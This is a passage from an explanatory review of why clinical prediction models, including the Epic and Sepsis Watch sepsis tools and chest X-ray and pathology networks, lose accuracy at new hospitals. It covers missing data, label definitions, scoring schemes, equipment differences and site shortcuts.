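A model trained at hospital A to use only the flag would predict about 133 deaths at hospital B, where 48 patients die. Its AUROC, which for a yes/no input is the average of sensitivity and specificity, would fall from 0.69 at A to 0.53 at B, even though the patients are identical and B has lactate values for 720 more of them. Recalibration could correct the predicted number of deaths but not the AUROC, because at B the flag barely separates those who die from those who survive.

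Deleting the flag doesn't necessarily remove the signal. Software often fills a gap with a constant, such as the average in the training data, and a model can learn to recognise that constant. At hospital A the average would also be too high for other patients, because it comes only from those whom doctors suspected of severe illness.

Researchers disagree about whether models should use patterns in which tests doctors order and when. The review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* warns that treating gaps in records as random throws away information, while exploiting them can tie a model to one institution's practice. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, challenge the common view that ignoring ordering patterns makes a model more portable. They trained a network on data from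 the first day of intensive care to jointly predict survival, the time until the next set of tests, and which of 21 tests doctors would order. When they moved models from weekday to weekend admissions, this network held up better than models that ignored ordering patterns. But weekday and weekend patients shared a hospital, a laboratory and much of the staff. Ordering could differ far more at another hospital, so the result only weakly supports relying on these patterns across sites.

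*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways missing measurements can make a model less reliable at a new hospital: more patients may lack a given measurement, or the model's errors among those patients may differ. The researchers predicted death in 106,488 patients at 82 US hospitals. Each model produced a set of possible outcomes that should contain the true one 90% of the time, rather than a single risk. The researchers picked the measurement whose recording rate varied most between hospitals, then set separate thresholds for including an outcome in the set for patients with and without that measurement. With logistic regression, a standard formula that adds up weighted inputs, the group further from the 90% target missed it by an average of 4.0 percentage points with a single threshold and 2.1 with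 separate ones.

Grouping patients by predicted risk worked even better, at 1.4 points with three groups, so the tests a patient had were not the most useful basis for grouping. The benefit also shrank when You and colleagues examined each hospital separately, and for one of the three types of model it became a small loss. One reason is that errors in opposite directions cancel out when hospitals are pooled. If the sets contain the true outcome 85% of the time at one hospital and 95% at another of equal size, the pooled figure matches the 90% target exactly.

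### When treatment changes the outcome

The outcomes in medical records depend on the care patients received. If a hospital sends every pneumonia patient with asthma straight to intensive care, those patients may die less often than others, and a model could learn to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. At a hospital without that policy, the model would dangerously underestimate their risk.

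The model's own alerts can also change the records. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* notes that Sepsis Watch, a sepsis warning system at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, may prompt staff to treat patients who then never develop sepsis. If the treatment prevented the sepsis, a correct warning looks like a false alarm in the data. Records from before and after such a system is introduced can therefore differ even within one hospital.

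### A Boston sepsis model in Berlin

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) illustrates how records, labels and scoring can all affect a single drop in accuracy. A German team applied a neural network trained on MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, to BerlinICU without retraining it. BerlinICU covers 40,132 admissions to eight intensive care units at the Charité hospital between 2012 and 2021. The network receives 48 measurements that vary over time, such as blood pressure, blood gases and urine output, along with age, sex, height and weight. Each of these 52 inputs has a flag showing whether its value is missing. Every hour, the network estimates the risk that sepsis will begin within six hours.

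When every hourly prediction was scored, AUROC was 0.84 on held-out Boston patients and 0.67 in Berlin, a drop of 0.17. A fixed-horizon scheme instead scored one prediction per patient, made six hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, six hours before the end of the record. With the same network and datasets, this scheme slightly raised the Boston AUROC and lowered the Berlin one to 0.61, increasing the drop to more than 0.23.

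Part of the Boston score came from patients without sepsis who were close to discharge. They are usually stable, which makes them easy to rank below people who are about to develop sepsis. To remove this advantage, the researchers paired each patient without sepsis with a randomly chosen sepsis patient and cut off the first patient's record at the time when the second became septic. This lowered the hourly AUROC by 0.06 in Boston and hardly changed it in Berlin, so the drop from Boston to Berlin shrank to 0.11. That is only slightly larger than the drops of 0.07 to 0.10 that the group had found earlier when it moved models trained on MIMIC-IV to Swiss, Dutch and other American data.

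The sepsis labels differed too. The Sepsis-3 definition requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in SOFA, a score of organ failure. Normally, an infection counts as suspected if doctors gave antibiotics and ordered a culture to look for microbes. BerlinICU has no microbiology data, so the team instead required antibiotics at least once every 24 hours for at least three days. That rule would have excluded 26% of the Boston sepsis cases, because those patients had less than three days of antibiotics. It also admits patients who received a long course of antibiotics without a culture.

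Moor and colleagues compared a similar antibiotic-only rule with the standard one on MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database that allows both. Of the suspected infections that either rule identified, both identified 69%. If the rules identified equal numbers of infections, each would miss about 18% of the other's cases.

The 0.84 and the 0.67 measure success at somewhat different tasks, so the difference between them doesn't reflect only how badly the network transfers. The three-day antibiotic criterion could make prediction easier by selecting more definite infections, or harder by including patients who received antibiotics as a precaution. Relabelling the Boston patients by the Berlin rule and rescoring the network would show how much the definition matters.

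Treatment also affects the sepsis label, because the SOFA organ failure score includes drugs that raise blood pressure. Starting a common one, noradrenaline, is enough alone to add at least two points. In Berlin, 43% of admissions involved such drugs, compared with 13% in Boston. The gap may reflect differences in patients or record-keeping, but a unit that starts these drugs earlier would also record more organ failure, and therefore more sepsis, in the same patients.

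One result suggests that the network learned something other than early sepsis. When the team tested how well the network's scores predicted sepsis up to 100 hours ahead, AUROC fell towards 0.5 in Berlin but stayed higher in Boston. Vital signs are unlikely to reveal an infection four days before it causes organ failure. The researchers suggest that the network may have picked up general signs of poor health or patterns specific to the Boston hospital. They also list the missing-value flags as a possible cause of the drop, though earlier studies of such flags had mixed results.

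The difference would mean more false alarms for staff in Berlin. With the threshold set to catch 80% of sepsis, patients without sepsis would trigger 0.25 alarms per hour in Boston and 0.55 in Berlin, or about 6 and 13 a day. Silencing repeat alarms for four hours would reduce the rates to 0.06 and 0.14 per hour, but Berlin would still have more than twice as many.

### The Epic sepsis model

The sepsis model best known for failing outside its source hospitals is a commercial product from Epic Systems, an American supplier of health-record software. Epic developed the first version, a logistic regression, on data from three healthcare organisations and released it in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

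*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, which was not one of the three health systems whose data Epic used to develop it. The AUROC was 0.63, far below what Epic had reported. At the alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) but raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

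Here too, the developer and the testers used different labels. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, one of the Michigan researchers explained in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The researcher considered that definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful, but did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. The gap between the two sets of results therefore reflects both the change of hospital and the different definitions of sepsis.

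Kamran and colleagues later examined how much the model depended on doctors' actions. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, which often mean that a doctor already suspects an infection. On 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, AUROC was 0.87 when all predictions up to discharge were counted, 0.62 with only those made before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, with only those made before any sign of treatment. Some of this drop is expected because earlier predictions have less data to use, but the model was clearly much better at recognising sepsis care than at anticipating sepsis. A model like this would also be prone to losing accuracy at a new hospital, where doctors may order cultures and antibiotics sooner, later or for other reasons.

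In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, based on decision trees, that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. No site ran the new version untuned, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from tuning.

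Sites still differed. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site needed a threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale and another needed 37. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, because those scores are unreliable. The study therefore excluded sepsis patients who met the criteria in that hour without a blood count. They made up 10% of sepsis cases at one system and 30% at another, partly because hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw and process blood. A hospital with a faster laboratory can therefore use the model for more patients, even if the scores it uses are no more accurate.

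As in Berlin, the scoring scheme strongly affects the result. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the second version on 31,951 hospital stays. AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction. Both figures come from the same group of patients, so comparing the first with another hospital's per-prediction figure would show a large drop or gain that did not exist.

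### Sepsis Watch, a model that travelled well

Sepsis Watch, a neural network trained on Duke patients from 2014 and 2015, did much better at new sites. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits in 2020 and 2021 to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. The preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, reports that between 16% and 24% of alerts were correct at thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

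The preprint reports AUROCs for Duke of 0.882 on held-out patients, 0.943 on patients from a later period and, in its discussion, 0.83 for the original model. The Ohio results are similar to the 0.943 and higher than the other two, so there is no sign of a drop.

Two features of the test made success more likely. The researchers used a label they had already developed, which required signs of inflammation, signs of organ damage and an order for a blood culture, and they didn't have to replace it because of missing data. Patients with and without sepsis were also easier to tell apart than in Berlin. Everyone in intensive care is seriously ill, but emergency departments see many people with minor problems, and only 3.4% of the Ohio visits led to sepsis within 36 hours.

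The blood-culture requirement also means that the model partly predicts what doctors will do, and its inputs include medication records. Some of its success may therefore come from recognising patients whom staff already suspected of having sepsis. Repeating the Michigan test with only predictions made before the first sign of treatment would show how much of its success comes from this. Still, the Ohio result is good evidence that a record-based model can rank patients as well at a new American health system five years later, without retraining.

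The Sepsis Watch and Berlin tests differed in country, type of patient, label and scoring, so the contrast between them does not prove that Sepsis Watch is the better model. A fair comparison would test both models on the same patients. Ways of deploying one model, such as using it unchanged or tuning it locally, would also need to be tested on the same patients. A later section compares these approaches.

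### ECGs and other waveforms

A waveform is a series of measurements, such as voltages, taken many times a second. Doctors usually record one to answer a clinical question, so its presence, like that of a lactate test, is informative. The signal itself also depends on the equipment.

A standard ten-second ECG has 5,000 values per lead when sampled 500 times a second, but 2,500 when sampled 250 times a second. If a network trained at the higher rate is given a recording made at the lower one, each heartbeat spans half as many values as expected, so a normal pulse of 70 beats per minute looks like 140. Resampling the recording easily fixes this mistake once somebody notices it.

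Filters are a subtler problem. ECG machines remove slow drift caused by breathing and movement, typically with a cut-off of 0.05 hertz for diagnosis and 0.5 hertz for bedside monitoring. But the drift resembles the sustained shift in voltage after each heartbeat (the ST segment) that can indicate a heart attack. With the simplest kind of filter, the fraction of a constant shift that remains after t seconds is

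e^(−2πft)

where f is the cut-off. After 0.3 seconds, 91% of the shift remains with the 0.05 hertz filter but only 39% with the 0.5 hertz one. Many machines use better filters, but manufacturers differ, and the stored file may not show which filter the machine applied. Filters that remove interference from the mains also differ, because the supply alternates at 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in the US.

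Missing leads cause another difficulty because the twelve leads of an ECG are not independent. For example, the voltage in lead II equals the sum of the voltages in leads I and III. PRISM's Stanford test broke this rule by copying one lead into all twelve channels, since three identical leads can satisfy it only when their voltage is zero. Lead aVR, which is normally close to an upside-down version of lead II, also became identical to it. The network therefore received tracings that no patient could produce. The copied lead may explain part of PRISM's drop of 0.125, but the test cannot show how much.

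Coarser summaries of a signal may transfer more easily. *Cardiorespiratory signature of neonatal sepsis* describes models for very small premature babies in three neonatal units. The software calculated simple statistics of heart rate and blood oxygen every ten minutes, including the average, the spread and how closely the two moved together. The researchers report that all four types of model performed well in external validation. Equipment can still affect these statistics, because oxygen monitors average readings over different lengths of time, and a longer average hides brief dips.

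Islam, Hanif and Kim (2026), in *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM*, predicted the next hour's vital signs, which are much coarser than waveforms. When they left out one hospital at a time, the methods kept the same ranking. This helps in choosing a method but gives little indication of how much accuracy drops, since all the methods could get worse together.

### Notes

Notes vary with the people who write them and the software they use. "RA" can mean rheumatoid arthritis, right atrium or room air, and the usual meaning depends on the department. Many hospitals provide templates that fill in normal findings unless the doctor changes them, so "lungs clear" from a template is weaker evidence than the same words typed by hand. Doctors also copy text from earlier notes, so a problem that has resolved may stay in the record for days.

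To protect patients, notes in the public MIMIC-IV database have three underscores in place of names, dates and other identifying details. A model trained on them would first process real names and dates at a working hospital. If the target hospital writes in German, as Berlin's does, its notes differ from the training notes in far more than local style.

When doctors write their notes also matters, because a model can use only notes that already exist. If doctors at the source hospital write notes during the first hour but those at the target hospital finish them at the end of the shift, the model would often have no notes to use at the target hospital. Retrospective tests can miss this if they date each note by the visit instead of by when the doctor saved it.

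### Molecular data

Molecular data include measurements of genes, gene activity and proteins. They pass through many steps before they reach a model, including collection, storage, chemical preparation, the instrument and the software that processes its output. Each step can introduce a batch effect, a systematic difference between samples that a laboratory processed at different times or places. A simple description of gene g in batch s is

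measured value = a(g, s) + b(g, s) × true value + noise

Here a is a shift and b is a stretch, and both can differ from gene to gene. Researchers usually measure gene activity on a base-2 logarithmic scale, where a shift of 1 makes a gene look twice as active as it is. ComBat and similar methods estimate the shift and stretch for each batch and remove them. These corrections cannot be trusted if one laboratory processed all the tumours and another processed all the healthy samples, because the effects of disease and laboratory then cannot be told apart in the data.

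Hospitals also differ in which genes they test. One may sequence 50 cancer genes and another 500, and when their data are merged, an untested gene can look like one without a mutation. The same tumour would also have a lower mutation count at the first hospital. Unlike a missing lactate result, these gaps usually depend on the laboratory's choice of test rather than on how ill a doctor thought the patient was.

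That makes them easier to imitate in training. *SHIFT* (2026) describes a model that predicts survival from genomic data across institutions with different tests. During training, the researchers simulated missing data so the model learned to work with whatever subset of measurements a patient had. Predictions improved for patients with incomplete data and in groups where nothing was missing. The method addresses genes that a hospital did not measure, but it would not by itself correct a batch effect in the genes the hospital did measure.

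## How models learn the hospital instead of the disease

A difference between hospitals does more harm when it also predicts the outcome. If one hospital has sharper X-rays and sicker patients, sharpness becomes a clue to the diagnosis. Such a clue is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. The shortcut still works on held-out patients from the source hospitals, so an internal test doesn't reveal the problem. The models in this section each take a single kind of data, mostly images.

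### Why training rewards shortcuts

A model can learn to use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting disease only if the inputs carry marks of the hospital, such as its scanner, stain or ordering habits, and the disease is more common at one hospital than at another. Training adjusts the model to lower its loss, which measures how far the predicted risks are from the labels, so it favors any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not that feature has medical meaning.

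Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 patients, and 30% of the patients at A and 5% of those at B have the disease. A rule based only on the hospital gives every patient at A a risk of 30% and every patient at B a risk of 5%. AUROC compares each of the 350 patients who have the disease with each of the 1,650 who don't, which makes 577,500 pairs.

| Patient with disease | Patient without disease | Pairs | Ranking by the rule |
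|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | Hospital B | 285,000 | Right |
| Hospital B | Hospital A | 35,000 | Wrong |
| Hospital A | Hospital A | 210,000 | Tie |
| Hospital B | Hospital B | 47,500 | Tie |

A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (285,000 + 257,500 / 2) / 577,500 = 0.72. Within either hospital, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. Predicting the overall rate of 17.5% for everyone gives a log loss, the usual training loss, of 0.464. The rule lowers it to 0.405.

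The hospital remains useful even after a model has learned real signs of disease. If the disease looks the same at both hospitals, then

odds of disease = odds at that hospital × p(image | disease) / p(image | no disease)

The odds of disease are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43 at hospital A and 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053 at hospital B. The best predictor for the pooled data therefore gives an image from A about eight times the odds of disease that it gives an identical-looking image from B. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) describe this as a calibration problem in which ordinary training fits the model's predictions for each group of patients to that group's disease rate in the training data.

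The adjustment is correct at A and B as long as their disease rates don't change. At a third hospital whose images all resemble A's, the model multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, which can make the predicted risks far too high but leaves the AUROC unchanged. If the third hospital instead has one scanner like A's and one like B's, and staff use them without regard to diagnosis, the factor of eight adds noise to the ranking of patients. If the scores are normally distributed and the signs of disease alone give an AUROC of 0.86, this noise would lower it to about 0.80. The loss could be larger if the model had learned easily detected features of the hospital instead of the harder signs of disease.

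### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The classic demonstration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of Indiana hospitals. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The table gives each network's AUROCs.

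| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the pooled test. The jointly trained network's pooled score of 0.931 therefore overstates how well it detects pneumonia, and it scored only 0.733 and 0.805 within the two hospitals. Its drop to 0.815 at Indiana mostly reflects the inflated pooled score. Its Indiana score (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885) was the highest of the three networks, but the order could be due to chance because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases.

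Another network, trained to identify the hospital each image came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have prevented this, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

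The same problem can arise within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network perfectly separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. Pneumonia labels were more common among the ward images (41.1%) than the emergency images (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

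Zech and colleagues tested whether the networks used such marks by building five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients per hospital. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC on new pooled images | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
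| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the pooled test. Its performance elsewhere seems to have fallen, judging by the Indiana column, but this is less certain because the intervals for the balanced cohort (0.645 to 0.819) and the most extreme one (0.552 to 0.730) overlap.

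### COVID-19 and the perfect shortcut

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negatives from another, so every systematic difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a model in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021).

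The first dataset combined 408 positive images, gathered by others from journal figures and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The second came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positive images from several hospitals and 96,270 negative ones from a single hospital. Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on held-out images from it but lost half their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the second dataset also did well on images from it and badly on the first, although their positive and negative training images came from the same region.

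The researchers then tested other explanations for the gap. Simpler models had the same gap, so the size of the network did not explain it. The gap also remained when the team counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. They tested this because some Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but normal-looking lungs, which would make the second dataset harder.

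Their most direct evidence came from editing images. They swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and compared the effect with swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers raised the negative image's log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered the positive image's by 5.63. Moving the shoulders to the top of another negative image, where they tended to be in the source of the positive images, raised its log odds by 6.57. These results show that the networks used markers and shoulder position, but because they come from individual images, they don't show how much of the overall drop each caused.

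The networks could also learn real signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate image generator to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and vice versa. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also changed markers and the edges of the image.

### Site signatures in a cancer archive

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public archive with more than 20,000 digital pathology slides, along with genetic and clinical data, from many hospitals and tissue banks. Researchers often train and test models on TCGA alone. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) examined whether this practice inflates results for six common cancers.

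A network identified which site had supplied a slide, with an average AUROC between 0.964 and 0.998 depending on the cancer. A network that used only clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, so differences between patients explain little of this performance. Standardising the slides' colours left the AUROC above 0.85 for every cancer. Many of the outcomes that researchers try to predict also varied by site, including, for breast cancers, receptor status, ancestry and progression within three years.

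Standard cross-validation divides patients into groups and tests on each group in turn after training on the others. If one site's patients are in every group, a model can learn the site's colours and its typical outcomes in training and use both in the test. Howard and colleagues proposed preserved-site cross-validation, which puts all the patients from a site into the same group. To keep the outcomes balanced, it picks the assignment of sites that minimises

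Σ (N_fc − N_f / k)², summed over outcome classes f and groups c

Here N_f is the number of patients with outcome f, N_fc is how many of them are in group c, and k is the number of groups. The researchers used three groups and perfectly balanced 32 of 58 features.

Across the 58 features, AUROC fell by an average of 0.069 when no site's data was split between the training and test sets. Of the 56 features that were predictable under standard cross-validation, 20 no longer were.

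| Feature | AUROC, standard | AUROC, sites kept whole |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Progression within three years, head and neck cancer | 0.614 | 0.548 |
| Mucinous type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Scores for features with a clear basis in the tissue, such as tumour grade and hormone-receptor status in breast cancer, changed little. Some of the genetic alterations are rare, so their scores may also have changed by chance.

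A model's performance can fall under preserved-site cross-validation even if it hasn't used a shortcut, because slides from an unfamiliar site can be harder when their colours are new. Howard and colleagues therefore looked at the University of Chicago, the only breast-cancer site where most patients had African ancestry. Models from standard cross-validation wrongly assigned African ancestry to images from that site significantly more often than models that had never trained on it. A site shortcut would produce this pattern, but the test included only 20 patients, three of them with European ancestry.

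Studies that cover several TCGA cancers at once face another difficulty. The two-character source code in each sample's barcode identifies both the site and the cancer study. Christiana Healthcare, for example, is A7 for breast cancer and A6 for colon cancer. A model can therefore predict the code well partly by recognising breast tissue.

Merging each institution's codes solves only part of the problem, because many institutions supplied samples of only some cancers. Even de Jong and colleagues' dataset covers only 20 of the 25 combinations of centre and cancer. It has no liver cancer from the Greater Poland Cancer Center, so a model that recognised that centre could rule out liver cancer without examining the tissue.

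*Biased data, biased AI* covers 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network trained on images of everyday objects identified a slide's institution with 70% accuracy, and features from one trained to classify TCGA cancers did so with 86%. Here too, some of that accuracy may come from recognising the type of cancer.

### Raising the correlation in steps

In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) controlled how strongly hospital and diagnosis were correlated in the training data. They used two hospitals from each of four pathology datasets and built training sets of fixed size, with correlations ranging from none to perfect. The test set always had no correlation, so knowing the hospital did not help predict the diagnosis.

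They measured the link by Cramér's V. For two classes and two centres,

V = √(χ² / M), with χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

where M is the number of training slides, O is the observed count for each pair of class and centre, and E is the count expected if the two were unrelated. Take 200 slides, with 100 from each centre and 100 of each class. If half of each centre's slides are malignant, V is 0. If 75 are malignant at one centre and 25 at the other, V is 0.5. At V = 1 all the malignant slides come from one centre, and a rule that recognises the centre is perfect in training and no better than guessing in the test.

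The team used six pathology foundation models, unchanged, to turn tiles into embeddings. An aggregator then combined each slide's embeddings into one prediction. One aggregator, ABMIL, takes a learned weighted average of the embeddings, while the other, TransMIL, also models the relations between them. The team trained every combination of foundation model and aggregator at V = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with five-fold cross-validation and ten random training sets for each setting.

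Their summary score, AUCC, is the area under the curve of balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) against V. It depends on both accuracy and stability, so a model that stays at 80% as V rises scores 80, the same as one that falls steadily from 90% to 70%. The table gives averages over the four datasets, with and without ComBat batch correction of each centre's embeddings.

| Foundation model | ABMIL | ABMIL with ComBat | TransMIL | TransMIL with ComBat |
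|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 85.0 | 84.0 | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| KEEP | 76.5 | 74.4 | 78.8 | 77.6 |
| Virchow2 | 72.2 | 70.6 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| UNI2 | 71.9 | 70.7 | 70.3 | 69.8 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 67.7 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| Kaiko | 67.3 | 67.1 | 65.3 | 66.0 |

Accuracy fell across models and datasets as the link grew stronger. ABMIL scored higher than TransMIL with five of the six models, and by 1.2 points on average over all six, so both the aggregator and the encoder matter. CONCH and KEEP, which were pretrained on paired images and text, had the highest averages. On TCGA breast cancer they scored between 86 and 91, while the other four scored between 59 and 67. But KEEP scored only 55 to 58 on CAMELYON16, so its advantage depends on the task. AUCC reflects both accuracy and stability, so a low score can also mean that a model was inaccurate even at V = 0.

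ComBat lowered the score in 34 of the 48 combinations of model, aggregator and dataset, and the average change was −0.63 points. The results differed by dataset.

| Dataset | Task | Slides | Raised by ComBat | Lowered by ComBat | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4SkIN | Benign or malignant skin tumour | 626 | 2 | 10 | −0.9 |
| CAMELYON16 | Cancer in a lymph node or not | 399 | 9 | 3 | +1.6 |
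| TCGA-BRCA | Ductal or lobular breast cancer | 204 | 1 | 11 | −2.3 |
| TCGA-NSCLC | Two types of lung cancer | 266 | 2 | 10 | −0.9 |

The largest gain was 7.8 points, for CONCH with TransMIL on CAMELYON16, and the largest loss was 8.5 points, for KEEP with ABMIL on TCGA-BRCA. One likely reason for the losses is the weakness of ComBat noted earlier, since at V = 1 disease and centre coincide completely in the training data. The published scores combine all five levels of V, so it is unclear whether ComBat helped when the link between disease and centre was weak.

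Some of the experiment's samples are small (TCGA-BRCA has only 39 lobular cancers), and it covers only two centres and two classes at a time. The test slides came from the same two centres as the training slides, so the results show the harm from a misleading link between centre and class, but not the further loss that a new hospital's stains and patients might cause.

### Decoding the site, using it and losing accuracy

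Three claims need different evidence, though people often treat them as one: that researchers can decode the hospital from a model's embeddings, that the model uses this information in its predictions, and that this use causes the loss of accuracy at a new hospital.

Decoding the source is the easiest to show. Zech, Howard and their colleagues trained networks to identify it, and the PathoROB benchmark showed the same for 20 pathology models. But a classifier can ignore information in its input. Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025), in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, measured how tightly the embeddings of eight encoders clustered by hospital. Stronger clustering was associated with lower diagnostic accuracy, but accounted for only 43% of the variation in accuracy with a simple classifier and 35% with ABMIL.

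For ECGs and electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity), even the direction of the relationship varies. *PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) compared how easily recording conditions could be decoded from each encoder with how well the encoder worked when conditions changed. On one EEG dataset, the encoders from which recording conditions were easiest to decode did worst under changed conditions, but on PTB-XL, a public ECG archive, the encoder from which they were hardest to decode did worst.

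Showing that a model uses a clue requires changing the clue, or its link with the label, and observing the model's predictions. A correlation between the clue and the predictions is not enough. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) gives the example of a hospital where left/right markers happen to accompany pneumonia. A model that correctly detects pneumonia would give higher scores to images with markers, even if adding or removing a marker had no effect on its scores. DeGrave and colleagues avoided this problem by exchanging markers, and Zech and Carretero avoided it by using controlled training sets.

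Mussabayeva and colleagues offer a more general test. They train one classifier on data in which the recording conditions are linked to the diagnosis, and a control classifier on the same data reweighted to remove the link. They then reweight the held-out records so that the link either matches the training data or is reversed, and calculate

G = (AUROC with link matched − AUROC with link reversed), exposed classifier − the same difference for the control

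The records and embeddings stay the same, so a large G means the exposed classifier relies on the recording conditions. In an EEG test with a deliberately created link, the exposed classifier lost 0.20 to 0.22 when the link was reversed, while the control was unaffected. Removing two dimensions from the embeddings restored the exposed classifier to the control's level without measurable loss on ordinary data.

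Results on real ECG devices were mixed. Removing one dimension eliminated 91% of G for one foundation model. For another, the same step would have lowered AUROC by 0.039, because that dimension also carried information about the diagnosis. For a pair of devices with almost no link to diagnosis, the test found no reliance.

The claim that a shortcut causes a drop at a new hospital has the weakest support. The EEG and Carretero experiments prove that a learned link can cause a loss, but they created the loss by changing the link among familiar sources. Zech's Indiana results come closest to supporting the claim because they combine controlled training with an outside test, but they rest on 39 cases. DeGrave and colleagues observed a large natural drop, ruled out some alternative explanations and showed that the networks used markers, but they did not remove the shortcuts to measure how much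 of the drop would disappear.

### Tests for shortcuts

The easiest check is to score a rule that predicts disease from the hospital alone on the pooled test set, and to report the model's AUROC within each hospital next to its pooled AUROC. In the Zech study, this would have put 0.861 for the hospital-only rule, and 0.805 and 0.733 for the model within individual hospitals, beside the headline 0.931.

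A site-balanced test set has the same disease rate at every hospital, so a rule that predicts disease from the hospital alone scores 0.5, the same as guessing. A harsher test keeps only the patients for whom the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Kina and Petersen ran this test for chest drains. Doctors insert these drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a network can detect the drain instead of the disease. In the study's training data, 75% of the images with a collapsed lung showed a drain, and 75% of the images without a collapsed lung showed no drain. One network scored 0.995 on test images that followed this pattern and 0.23 on those that broke it.

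When the researchers recalibrated the scores separately for patients with and without a drain, AUROC was 0.73 on both sets. So the network had also learned signs of the disease, but it gave the drain too much weight. The whole test set had only 100 images. Recalibrating this way also requires knowing each patient's group, which is simple for a drain but not for a hospital absent from the training data.

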